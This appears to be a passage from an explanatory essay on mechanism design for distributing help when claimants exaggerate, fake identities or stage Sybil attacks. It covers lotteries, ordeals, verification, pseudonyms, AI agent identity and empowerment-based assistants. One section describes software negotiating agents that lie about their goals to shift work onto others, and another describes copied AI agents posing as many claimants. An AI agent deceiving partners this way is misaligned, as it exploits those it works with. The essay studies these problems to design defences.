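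To measure the damage from exaggeration, Salamat and colleagues simulated 1,440 situations with three partners each. They took the rule that would be best for honest partners and let the partners exploit it. The loss was greatest at intermediate levels of scarcity, averaging 36.4% when the stock covered 40% of expected need and 34.0% when it covered 60%. When stock is very low, the rule already limits how much even a large claim can get, and when there is plenty, partners get what they need without lying.

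Switching to the best honest rule recovered part of the loss. When a surplus harmed partners little (*α* = 0.1), the average gain was 12.01% if needs varied little between partners and 7.92% if they varied a lot. With highly variable needs, raising *α* to 5 increased the gain only slightly, to 8.49%. These are averages over all levels of stock, so they are not directly comparable with the 36.4%. The simulations assume that every partner exploits the rule perfectly. Real groups include people who tell the truth, so a rule designed for honest partners would do less badly there.

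### Lotteries near the cutoff

A cap cannot stop people from exaggerating their need for something almost everyone wants, such as a subsidised flat. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) considers applicants who can make themselves look more deserving than they are, but must spend more resources to tell a bigger lie. The helper wants the goods to go to the most deserving and also cares how much applicants waste on faking.

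The following example applies their model. A housing office has 100 flats and 200 applicants, whose true scores for need are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Faking one extra point takes effort worth a tenth of a flat to the applicant. If the office ranks applicants strictly and everyone is honest, the cutoff is 50. But an applicant with a true score of 45 could reach 50 with effort worth only half a flat, so the cutoff rises. It settles at 60, which an applicant with a true score of 50 could reach only with effort worth a whole flat. The 20 or so applicants between 50 and 60 fake scores of 60. Together they waste effort worth about 10 flats, and the same people get flats as if everyone had been honest.

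Now suppose the office runs a lottery near the cutoff. Applicants at 45 or below have no chance, those at 55 or above are certain of a flat, and between those scores each point adds ten percentage points to the chance of winning. Faking a point costs a tenth of a flat's value and raises the expected gain by the same amount, so nobody has a reason to do it. An applicant who scores 52 has a 70% chance of a flat without faking anything. Under strict ranking, the same applicant would get a flat but spend 80% of its value on faking. Everyone between 45 and 60 is better off, and nobody is worse off. The office loses some accuracy, since the 10 flats it hands out by lottery go to applicants who score 51.7 on average instead of 52.5.

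Li and Qiu prove that in large programmes of this sort, the best rule always includes such a lottery for the "middle types" around the cutoff. It ranks all other applicants strictly, even if some of them then fake, and never uses a lottery that reduces faking without ending it.

As more applicants compete for a single prize, the best rule comes closer to a contest in which the top score wins. But a pure contest remains worse for the helper than the best rule by a fixed proportion, however many people apply, because it leads those near the top to put a lot of resources into faking. Drawing lots among a few almost equally deserving candidates avoids most of that waste.

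These results depend on the helper caring about the applicants' welfare as well as about who wins. They also assume that faking is equally easy for everyone. Li and Qiu leave open whether lotteries are still best when some people are better at faking than others.

### Ordeals

A helper that can't deter lying directly may be able to make its help less attractive to those who don't need it. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) begins with a case of feigned incapacity. A government wants to tax a high earner, whose wage is 2, and give the money to a low earner, whose wage is 1. It can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so the high earner can work less and pass for someone with low ability.

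Both people in the example value consumption and free time in the same way, with a utility of ln(consumption) + ln(10 − effort). The government makes the transfer as large as it can without tempting the high earner to pose as a low earner.

| Scheme | Transfer | Low earner's own income | Low earner's utility | High earner's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.0 | 3.219 | 3.912 |
| Low earner chooses own income | 1.25 | 4.375 | 3.454 | 3.783 |
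| Recipients may earn at most 3.6 | 1.575 | 3.6 | 3.500 | 3.748 |

The income limit leaves the person the scheme is meant to help better off, even though it restricts what they can earn. Earning slightly less than they would like hurts a low earner only a little, but it hurts an impostor much more, because the impostor is already earning far less than suits them. The scheme can therefore offer a larger transfer without attracting impostors.

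Goods can work the same way. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine a programme that pays $5,000 to people who report an income of $1,000. The truly poor spend $2,000 of their money on basic housing, while impostors with $9,000 in hidden income live somewhere better. If the government replaces $2,000 of the cash with basic housing, the poor lose nothing, but impostors get housing they value at less than $2,000.

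An *ordeal* is the extreme case, a burden that does nobody any direct good. Suppose a benefit is worth 100 units of well-being to a needy applicant and 10 to a less needy one. If a tedious procedure takes 11 units from each, the needy applicant still gains 89, while the other would lose 1 and so has no reason to apply.

Whether the ordeal is worthwhile depends on how many pretenders there are relative to needy applicants. If the helper gives up the equivalent of 50 units to provide the benefit, deterring a pretender produces a net gain of 40, because the helper keeps 50 and the pretender misses out on 10. Each needy applicant, however, loses 11. The ordeal is therefore worthwhile only if there are more than about 28 pretenders for every 100 needy applicants.

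A burden on claimants works best when it is lighter for people in real need. Nichols and Zeckhauser suggest that a rule paying for treatment only in hospital may do this, since most very sick patients would want to be there anyway. They also mention an exception, a girl with encephalitis who would have been better off at home and for whom President Reagan had the rule waived. A burden can also be heavier for people in need, as a long form is for someone who struggles to read, and then it keeps out the wrong people. Field evidence on aid programmes can show how often this happens.

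### Checking claims

A helper that can check claims faces a trade-off between how often it checks and how severely it punishes. Suppose a lie brings a gain of *g*. If the helper catches the liar, it takes back the gain and imposes a further penalty *F*. Lying doesn't pay if the chance of a check is at least

*g* / (*g* + *F*)

To deter a lie worth 100, the helper has to check one claim in five if the penalty is 400, and half of all claims if the penalty is 100. With no penalty, the helper has to check every claim, because a liar who only has to return the money loses nothing by trying.

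In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) work out whom to check when the helper has one item to give, each check uses resources and the only penalty is withholding the item. The helper picks a favoured partner and a threshold. If all the others report values below the threshold, the favoured partner gets the item without a check. Otherwise the helper checks whoever reports the highest value and gives them the item only if the report is true.

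With a threshold of 6 and reports of 5 and 4 from the others, the favoured partner gets the item even if its own value is only 3. The helper loses 2 in value but avoids a check. If one of the others reports 8, the helper checks that claim. *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (2022) explains that nobody gains by lying under this rule. Exaggeration can win the item only by triggering a check, which the liar fails. If the partners look alike beforehand, the helper can choose the favoured one at random.

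Sometimes the helper can check a claim only after handing over the prize, and can take back only part of its value. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, find that with many applicants the helper should then shortlist everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, and pick a winner from the shortlist at random. The chance of being shortlisted gives weak applicants something to lose by lying. If the penalty takes away 40% of the prize's value, a liar who is sure to be shortlisted keeps 60% of it if they win the draw, so an honest weak applicant needs at least a 60% chance of being shortlisted to do as well. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) also combines merit with a lottery, for a helper that has several items and can make only a fixed number of checks.

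If the helper deals with the same partners again and again, it can use future help as the penalty. In the simplest scheme that Dai and colleagues analyse, the partner with the highest claim wins each round, the helper checks the winner with probability *p*, and it permanently excludes anyone it catches lying. If the most a partner can gain in a round is 1, honesty is best whenever

*p* × (expected future benefit) ≥ 1

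With three partners, 1,000 rounds and *p* = 0.1, the helper makes about 100 checks. Dai and colleagues prove a bound that limits the group's total loss from lies to at most 60 in this case.

Exclusion becomes a weaker threat as the end approaches, because partners have less future help to lose. Dai and colleagues therefore also designed a scheme that checks partners more often as time passes, and checks those that rarely win more often than others. For three partners, it has an equilibrium in which the total loss is at most 9, however long the relationship lasts. The helper has to estimate from possibly false claims how often each partner would win if everyone were honest. To correct these estimates, the helper lets partners flag any that look biased, and the scheme gives them an incentive to do so.

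The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, but that saves little in a short relationship. Suppose each of the three wins a third of the time and, in every round, at least one of them values the resource at 0.5 or more. The formula then implies roughly 580 checks in 1,000 rounds, far more than the simple scheme requires, but only about 2,200 in a million rounds.

Permanent exclusion is also a harsh penalty if the liar is poor and will really need help later. It does not deter someone who can return under another name.

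### Learning from work that people do for themselves

A helper may also be able to learn what people want by watching them work. In an *assistance game*, a robot acts on behalf of a person whose preferences it doesn't know at first. With one person, both sides do better if the robot learns those preferences correctly. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what changes when the robot serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards.

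Each person then has a reason to mislead the robot. Suppose it sets a shared thermostat to the average of the temperatures that two people choose when it watches them. One wants 20 degrees and the other 24, so honest choices lead to 22. If the second person chooses 28 instead, the average becomes 24, which is what that person wants. A second 2020 paper, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, gives a fast method for computing such misleading demonstrations against a common family of learning algorithms, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect the robot.

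A better learning algorithm cannot fully solve this. A theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard implies that, if people can have any preferences, a rule that nobody can manipulate must limit the choice to two outcomes, let one person decide, or pick at random between rules of these kinds. The theorem does not apply to the uniform rule, which assumes single-peaked preferences, or to auctions, which use money.

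Fickinger, Critch and colleagues look for an escape in the demonstrations themselves. If people are doing real work for themselves while the robot watches, a misleading demonstration costs them something. Each person chooses a way of working to maximise

*β* × (reward from own work) + (reward from what the robot does later)

where *β* is the weight of their own work. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Anyone who does something other than what suits them best loses at least 1 point of their own reward, which counts *β* times. The robot's later behaviour can be worth at most 10 points to them. So if *β* is above 10, no lie is worth telling, whatever method the robot uses to combine people's preferences. In general, *β* must exceed the maximum reward *M*. If rewards need not be whole numbers, it must exceed *M*/*γ*, where *γ* is the smallest gap between anyone's best option and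 their next best.

This condition is demanding. When *β* is above 10 and both kinds of reward are at their maximum, people's own work provides more than ten-elevenths of the total, so the guarantee covers only robots whose help adds little. The paper also defines *M* as the limit for a single step. Over a task with *T* steps, the robot's behaviour could be worth up to *T* × *M*, so *β* would have to exceed that. If two options suit someone equally well, they can still choose the one that influences the robot more.

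Smaller weights still reduce the room for manipulation. In a vote among three people with three options, a third of the possible preferences allow manipulation when a person's vote has no direct effect on them. The share falls to a ninth when each voter cares as much about their own choice as about the group's.

The theorem is about what people want and doesn't directly apply to what they are able to do. Someone who picks apples instead of pears probably prefers apples, but someone who picks very few apples may be weak or may just dislike the work. The theorem also leaves out the effort people save by doing less, which made idling attractive in the earlier meals example. People still lose something when they do badly at work that matters to them, so the general idea holds for ability too, but the condition for honesty is different.

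### Lying about a goal

Partners can also shift work onto a helper by claiming to want less than they do. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996), Zlotkin and Rosenschein analysed software agents that bargain over a shared task. In one example, two agents want to rearrange the same blocks. One wants a black block on a grey one in a certain place, and the other wants a white block on a grey one next to it. Either agent would need 8 moves to reach its goal alone. Together they can reach both goals in 8 moves, with one agent making 2 and the other 6. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the easier role, so each expects to make 4 moves instead of 8.

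Suppose the first agent falsely says that it will accept any block under the black one. An agent with that goal could reach it alone in 2 moves and would refuse any deal that required more, so the other agent has to make the remaining 6. The other agent's goal happens to require an arrangement that puts a grey block under the black one, so the liar still gets what it wanted. The liar now saves 6 moves and the honest agent only 2.

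The liar must know the other agent's goal, and the trick works because that agent's moves happen to achieve the hidden goal. In simpler tasks without such side effects, an agent that hides part of its goal has to do that part itself, which usually makes the lie pointless. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found no incentive-compatible rule for problems like block-moving when goals are hidden.

They had more success when agents knew each other's goals and could hide only how much a goal was worth to them. An agent that seems to care less gets a smaller share of the work, so both have a reason to play down their interest. Under a strict rule, there is no deal if both say their goals are not worth reaching alone. This discourages understatement, but it also blocks deals between agents that really need each other. A more tolerant rule allows those deals by letting the agents keep bargaining, but each agent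 can then gain by understating its interest a little further.

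## One claimant posing as many

A cap on meals and a ban on liars work only if each claimant has only one name. The household that needs 10 meals gets 5 under the cap. If it registers as two households that need 5 each, the cap falls to 3.33, but the household collects that amount twice, for a total of 6.67. If the helper bans one of the names, the household can still claim meals under the other.

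In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) describes this exploit in networks where computers store files for one another. Such networks keep copies of a file on several machines in case one is faulty or hostile, but the copies offer little protection if all those machines are really one. Douceur distinguishes an *entity*, such as a real machine, from an *identity*, the name by which others know it. In a Sybil attack, one entity forges several identities.

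An incentive-compatible rule doesn't necessarily stop one claimant from posing as many, because it removes the gain from false claims only when the list of partners is fixed. A false name lengthens the list and can produce results that no single claim could.

### What an extra name is worth

Suppose a helper splits 100 units equally among ten applicants, so that each gets 10. Nobody has to state a need, so nobody can exaggerate one. But one applicant can add names at a cost of 2 units each. With *k* names, that applicant collects

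100*k* / (9 + *k*)

Going from *k* names to *k* + 1 adds

900 / ((9 + *k*)(10 + *k*))

The twelfth name brings in 2.14 units and the thirteenth only 1.95, so the applicant stops at twelve.

| Names used | Collected | Spent on false names | Net | Left for each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 18.18 | 2 | 16.18 | 9.09 |
| 12 | 57.14 | 22 | 35.14 | 4.76 |
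| 13 | 59.09 | 24 | 35.09 | 4.55 |

If all ten applicants do this, they settle at a total of 45 names, with five people using four names each and five using five. They still collect 10 units each on average, but they spend 7 of those on false names. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, analyse this kind of game and note that it has no equilibrium if names are free, because an applicant can always gain by adding another name.

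The helper would have to charge at least 8.18 units per name to deter even the first false one. If it charged that much for every name, honest applicants would keep only 1.82 of their 10 units. With *n* applicants, the necessary charge is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of an honest share, which approaches the whole share as *n* grows.

Help based on need is even easier to exploit. Suppose a helper gives anyone with fewer than 10 units enough to reach 10. An actor with 20 units doesn't qualify, but it can split its units among four names with 5 each and collect 5 for each name, or 20 in total. With ten names holding 2 units each, it would collect 80. A helper that checks the balances will find them all correct, because the actor lied only about the number of people.

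### Rules that make extra names useless

*Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) calls a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody ever benefits from using more than one identity. The usual definition also requires the rule to be incentive-compatible.

A helper can make an equal split false-name-proof by giving away less in total as the list grows, which Mazorra Roig and Della Penna call "pie shrinking with crowding". A person who adds a second name collects two shares instead of one, so each new name must at least halve the share to remove the gain. A helper that would give a lone applicant all 100 units could then give ten applicants at most about 0.2 units each, or less than 2 in total.

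If the helper knows there are ten real applicants, it can halve every share for each name beyond the tenth. Someone who adds one false name then gets two shares of 5 instead of one share of 10, and so gains nothing. But everyone else's share also drops from 10 to 5, and the same would happen if the eleventh name belonged to a real person the helper had missed.

False names also affect group decisions. Suppose a donor will pay for either a well or a school and holds an online vote. Under majority rule, anyone can win by voting under enough false names. Among rules that treat all voters and both options alike, essentially the best one that gives no one a reason to use false names is to choose an option if every vote is for it and otherwise toss a coin. Even if 100 people want the well and one wants the school, each option has a 50% chance. With more than two options, the best rule is to pick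 two at random and apply the same procedure to them.

Voting rules can work better when each extra name has a small cost. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule that gives each of two options a 50% chance in a tie and raises the leader's chance by one percentage point for each vote in its lead. An extra vote is then worth at most a hundredth of what the voter gains from winning, so nobody adds names that cost more than that. Once the lead reaches 50 votes, the leading option always wins, as it would under majority rule.

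Payments don't solve the problem for a helper with one item to give. Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, study partners who each privately value the item at some amount, and look for rules that meet five conditions:

- Someone who values the item at nothing pays nothing.
- The helper always gives the item away.
- The helper treats all partners alike.
- Nobody gains by misreporting their value.
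- Nobody gains by adding a name.

Many rules, including a free lottery, meet the first four conditions. But anyone can improve their odds in a lottery by entering twice. Pan and colleagues prove that the only rule that meets all five is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, with a fair draw for ties.

The proof starts with one partner who values the item at *u* and *n* − 1 others who value it at a smaller amount, *v*. The first partner can add a name that bids *v*. If that partner's original bid wins with probability *x* in the larger group, the added name wins with probability (1 − *x*)/*n*, and the item is then worth at least *u* − *v* more than its price. To remove this temptation, the partner's payoff must fall by at least

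(*u* − *v*)(1 − *x*)/*n*

whenever another low bidder joins. But 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, and the payoff cannot keep falling for ever. So *x* must get arbitrarily close to 1 as the group grows, which means that the highest bidder is almost certain to win. Pan and colleagues then extend the argument to small groups.

A food bank can hardly use such an auction, but the theorem doesn't rule out every alternative. It doesn't cover cases with several identical items where each person wants only one. A helper willing to keep the item sometimes has more rules to choose from. Some lotteries also meet a weaker standard, under which a claimant doesn't gain on average by adding names if everyone else is honest. In one such lottery, the helper draws lots among everyone who values the item above a threshold.

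Some rules without payments also resist false names if nobody wants more than one item, as with school places. *False-name-proof Matching* (Todo and Conitzer, 2013) examines *deferred acceptance*, in which students apply to their first choice and each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest. Rejected students apply to their next choice until there are no more rejections. Inventing another applicant never helps a student, because it can only add competition.

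Todo and Conitzer's model has one place per school and no ties in anyone's preferences. It also assumes that schools prefer stronger characteristics and that students can fake only weaker ones. This assumption fits exams, which a student can fail on purpose but can't pass by pretending. Under the same assumptions, they prove a more limited result for *top trading cycles*, a rule that lets applicants trade their priorities. The rule is false-name-proof if false names can claim only characteristics that the applicant could have claimed personally. If false names can claim any characteristics but can't take a place, the schools' rankings must also meet a further condition.

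Giving priority to need reverses the assumption about characteristics, because applicants can gain by failing on purpose, as in the meal test. Todo and Conitzer prove that if an applicant can overtake someone else by faking, no rule can both keep everyone honest and always give an item to the person who wants it most and has the highest priority for it. This holds even if everyone has only one name.

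Sometimes a false name does no harm. Suppose a well costs 90 units and is worth 80 to one household and 35 to another. Everyone who uses it must pay an equal share, and households drop out if their share is more than the well is worth to them. The second household won't pay 45, and the first won't pay 90 alone, so nobody gets a well. If the first household registers twice, the share per name falls to 30. The first household then pays 60, the second pays 30, and both are better off.

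*On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2024) compares this equal-share rule with Sybil-proof alternatives, using a measure of social cost that counts both spending and the value lost by people left out. It considers rules for a fixed-cost service that use no randomness, treat everyone alike, give people no reason to lie about what the service is worth to them, never charge anyone more than that and always cover the cost. If such a rule is also Sybil-proof and meets a technical continuity condition, its worst-case social cost for *n* people is more than (*n* + 1)/2 times the lowest possible, or 5.5 times for ten people. Under equal sharing, the worst case is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* times the lowest possible, or about 2.9 times for ten people, and Mazorra shows that this limit still holds when people use false names sensibly.

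### Starting again under a new name

The threat of withholding future help is also weaker when people can easily take new names. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the group found out that she was lying, she moved to one for survivors of sexual abuse and then to others. Her last known claim was that she was dying of AIDS. After another deception, in a group of about 400 parents of premature babies, members agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were parents, but the suspicion put off some newcomers.

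In Friedman and Resnick's model, many people meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if neither does, both get 0. Someone who exploits a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fraction *α* of the people. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a cheat with a new name looks just like a newcomer.

If names were permanent, people could punish cheats and cooperate almost all the time. When names are free, trusting newcomers makes cheating pay, because a cheat can take 2 and return the next round with a clean record. Newcomers therefore have to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established members who sometimes exploit them. Changing names no longer pays because a cheat would have to go through this again. The average payoff per round is

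1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

compared with 1 under permanent names. If people stay for ten rounds on average (*α* = 0.1), the loss is about 5%, and if they stay for five, it is 11%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better if *α* is below 0.3, the population is large and people occasionally make mistakes. If nobody made mistakes, everyone could trust newcomers and threaten to stop cooperating for good after a single offence. But when people do make mistakes, carrying out that threat would soon end all cooperation.

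Honest newcomers bear most of the burden. Each time an established member exploits one, the newcomer's payoff falls by 2 and the member's rises by only 1, so half of the newcomer's loss benefits no one. An aid office that makes new applicants wait puts a similar burden on someone who has just lost their home.

An entry fee would avoid the waste, but a fee high enough to deter rich participants from cheating may exclude poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters a hundred times less to rich participants than to poor ones. Cheating once brings an extra payoff of 1, so only a fee above 100 would deter a rich cheat. A poor participant who stays for ten rounds gains 10 from taking part, so they would not join at that fee.

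### Limiting the number of names

Instead of charging money, a network can make every new participant's computer solve a difficult puzzle. Douceur shows that an attacker with twelve times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as twelve participants. Everyone must also solve their puzzles at the same time, or the attacker can solve them one after another and add fake participants without limit.

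Letting existing members vouch for new ones has similar weaknesses. If five members must vouch for each new name, five conspirators can approve as many false names as they like. Even a lone attacker with minimal resources can present a different name to each group of five honest members, unless all the honest members run their checks at the same time. With 100 honest members, the attacker can get 20 names this way.

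Douceur concludes that a large network cannot realistically rule out Sybil attacks without a trusted authority that certifies identities. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* found that certification was the most commonly cited solution, but noted that Douceur had not explained how the authority would limit each entity to one identity.

Helpers can also look for suspicious clusters of accounts. Someone with many false accounts can easily link them to one another, but will struggle to get strangers to accept them as friends. If a group of accounts is connected to known real people only through one account, the group may be fake. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method that excludes such groups. To guard against *k* conspirators, it removes all accounts that are connected to trusted ones only through *k* or fewer others, and repeats this until no such accounts remain. This also removes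 real people with few connections, who may include those who have just arrived in a country. Limiting the number of accounts per internet address is simpler, but many people may share one address, for example in a shelter.

### Proving that someone is one person

*Proof of personhood* is evidence that an account belongs to a real person, ideally one who has no other account. CAPTCHAs, the online puzzles meant to stop automated registration, don't stop one person from opening several accounts by hand. Researchers have tried to design memory tests that a person could pass only once, but Conitzer and Yokoo judged them far too unreliable for practical use.

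An authority could instead check who people are and give each of them a single *personhood credential*. One objection is privacy, since people may not want a helper to know their name. Members of an AIDS support group, for example, may fear that people they know will learn about their condition.

Friedman and Resnick proposed a way for people to prove that they have only one certified pseudonym without revealing who they are. In their analogy, an applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope lined with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name. The issuer checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the letter, which the applicant can then show as proof, and the issuer never learns which pseudonym it signed.

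A cryptographic technique called a *blind signature* does the same with digital keys. The issuer could still guess who owns each pseudonym by watching which new one appears after each request, so people should wait a random time before using theirs. Each person gets one pseudonym per community. If several support groups counted as one community, they could all exclude someone who had faked an illness in one of them, without learning that person's name.

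### AI agents that anyone can copy

These checks don't transfer easily to AI agents, programs that can carry out tasks on their own. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent has no body for a biometric check and no legal identity. Its owner can also copy it at almost no cost. A person who has passed a personhood check could give the credential to a thousand copies, and each would appear to have a human behind it.

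Ramil and colleagues propose to identify an agent by its underlying model, its behaviour, a cryptographic key, and a record of the person who authorised it to act. Checks on the model and behaviour can catch an owner who registers one model and secretly runs another. But they can't show how many claimants there are, because two strangers may use identical copies of an agent and one person may run ten different models. A search for clusters of similar behaviour could also flag honest people who use the same product. Keys don't help either, since anyone can create as many as they like.

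The authorisation record is more useful because it lets the helper count people or companies instead of agents. In the equal split, twelve agents working for one person would then share a single portion of 10 units. Someone still has to check that the people are distinct, and a company could get around the limit by setting up subsidiaries.

How feasible this is depends on who controls the system. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation governs all the agents, it can keep its own list of owners. If several organisations share a platform, they can agree on registration rules. On the open internet, no central authority can impose such rules.

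Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure that is still missing. In *Toward Web 4.0*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at standards for Ethereum, a blockchain network where agents can make transactions. Only 2 of the 13 standards that deal directly with AI or agents were final, though developers already use some drafts.

### People without papers

Blind signatures protect privacy, but the issuer still has to verify each applicant's identity. This can exclude people without documents, including some of those most in need. Suppose an identity check stops one applicant from claiming under twelve names, but one of the nine honest applicants has no papers. The other eight now get 11.11 units each instead of 4.76. The one without papers gets nothing, and would have been better off without the check.

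Sometimes a helper doesn't have to check everyone. In a vote that one option wins by 60 to 40, Conitzer and Yokoo's method checks only 41 of the winning voters. If any of them don't respond, the helper discards their votes and starts again. In general, the helper must check at least two names from every set that one person could have profited from using. In the equal split, any two names could be such a set, so the helper has to check everyone.

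A helper can also count people without asking who they are. Douceur's requirement that all checks happen at once can be met by handing out food at every distribution point at the same hour, so that nobody can collect food from two of them. However, this excludes people who are too ill to come or can't leave work.

The helper can also give people without papers a smaller amount that isn't worth faking a name for. If a false name costs 2 units, the helper can safely give 2 units to anyone who asks, but that is only a fifth of the normal share.

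## Assistants that raise a partner's options instead of trusting its claims

A helper could guard against false claims of need by not asking its partner what they need. A robot that sees someone stuck behind heavy boxes can clear a path without asking where they want to go or how badly they need to get there. It only has to work out which boxes restrict the person most. Several research groups have designed assistants this way, using a measure called *empowerment*.

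### Measuring options in bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who introduced it in 2005, borrowed the idea of *channel capacity* from communication theory. The capacity of a telephone line is the most information it can carry from speaker to listener. Here the agent's actions take the place of the speaker's words, and the later state of the world takes the place of what the listener hears:

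empowerment = max [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the state *S* after a set number of steps. *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the agent's actions, *A*. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

In a room where every move works as intended, the actions determine the outcome, so the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the person is equally likely to end up in any of the *n* cells they can reach, which gives log₂ *n* bits. Opening a door that lets a person reach 16 cells instead of 4 therefore raises the value from 2 bits to 4. If the floor instead carried the person to a random cell whatever they did, the value would be 0 bits, even though they could end up in any of the 16.

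Because the scale is logarithmic, extra options count for more when a person has few. Twelve extra cells add 2 bits for someone who has 4, but only about 0.8 for someone who already has 16.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants by trial and error to maximise

ordinary reward + *c* × (the person's empowerment)

The ordinary reward covers matters unrelated to the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and *c* sets how much empowerment counts. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and another leads somewhere the person can already reach, so the robot opens only the other two.

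In a simulated test, heavy blocks trapped a person in a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. It estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 paths and taking the logarithm of the number of different outcomes. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with others that tried to guess the goal from the person's moves, using 100 randomly chosen goals.

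| Assistant | Success, person in corner | Success, person in centre | Average steps to goal, centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 100% | 1.91 |
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 92% | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all cells | 90% | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% | 4.8 |

Assistants that guessed wrong sometimes put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside it and gave no further clues, so both were stuck. The empowerment assistant avoided this, but the person took longer to reach the goal.

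Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with a software copilot that could override their controls but couldn't see the landing site. The copilot couldn't count possible positions because they vary continuously in this game. As a rough substitute for empowerment, it simulated ten random continuations and measured how much the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% of the time with one trained without the empowerment term. Both copilots also earned a reward for landings during training, so the study tested empowerment as an addition to a known task. When the researchers gave the term too much weight, the copilot focused on hovering and could prevent people from landing.

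Random continuations are a poor guide in more complicated settings. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, therefore used *effective empowerment*, which measures the influence of the actions a person actually takes. Their assistant predicts the future both with and without knowledge of the person's latest action. Its reward is

log₂ [*P*(future | situation, action) / *P*(future | situation)]

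If an action raises the chance of an outcome from 25% to 100%, the ratio is 4 and the reward is 2 bits. If the action doesn't change the prediction, the reward is zero. The assistant tries to maximise the total reward over time, giving later rewards less weight. To estimate the ratio, the researchers trained neural networks to match each situation with the future that followed it and to reject unrelated futures.

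Myers and colleagues also proved a link between this measure and people's success:

√(effective empowerment) ≤ (*β*/*e*) × (average reward)

Here *β* describes how reliably the person picks good actions, and *e* is about 2.718. An assistant that achieves high effective empowerment therefore guarantees the person a certain average reward. The proof assumes a long enough horizon, a world in which the person can reach every state, and goals spread evenly over those states.

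On a grid with two blocks, the new assistant did about as well as Du and colleagues' assistant. With more blocks, the new one did much better, while the older one did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested both in Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare meals together. The table shows average scores.

| Kitchen layout | Effective empowerment | Guessing the player's reward | Method of Du and colleagues | Random moves |
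|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The "human" player was a program that imitated people. Myers and colleagues didn't test real users, who might behave differently.

### Language-model assistants

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a language model that suggests code as a person types. To their knowledge, nobody had trained a language-model agent this way before. When a programmer types a standard opening line, the keystrokes are easy to predict and so have little influence on the future. An assistant can type this text and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make.

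The method requires no ratings from users. The researchers took programs that another language model had written for 4,138 contest questions and cut each at a random point. They then found the longest continuation whose total probability, estimated by a language model, stayed above 2^(−*η*). They trained the assistant to suggest that continuation and stop. In the simulated tests *η* was 0.32, so the cutoff was about 0.8. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.6, their running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after the third.

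Predictability is only a proxy for influence, because text that is hard to predict may not matter. For example, a variable's name can be hard to guess but make no difference to what the program does.

In tests where another model played the programmer, the method raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline trained without the cutoff. The researchers also asked 18 people to try the assistant alongside an untrained version limited to short suggestions. They set *η* to 4 for this study, a much looser cutoff of about 6%. Of the participants, 78% said they would enjoy the trained assistant more in practice. Participants accepted 8.08% of the trained assistant's suggestions and 6.18% of the untrained version's, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted from the trained assistant. It made far fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, so people accepted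 slightly fewer in total. All the tasks were contest problems, and the assistant was a small model that completed text, not an agent that carries out whole jobs.

This coding assistant has no built-in reason to give more to a user who seems weak, because it doesn't estimate the user's ability or choose between users. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI assistants, relates empowerment to learning. In some of its tests, a simulated student asks for guidance but not the answer, and the assistant scores well if it helps without revealing it. A student who pretended to be lost might get such an assistant to explain more, but not to do the homework.

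### When more options don't help

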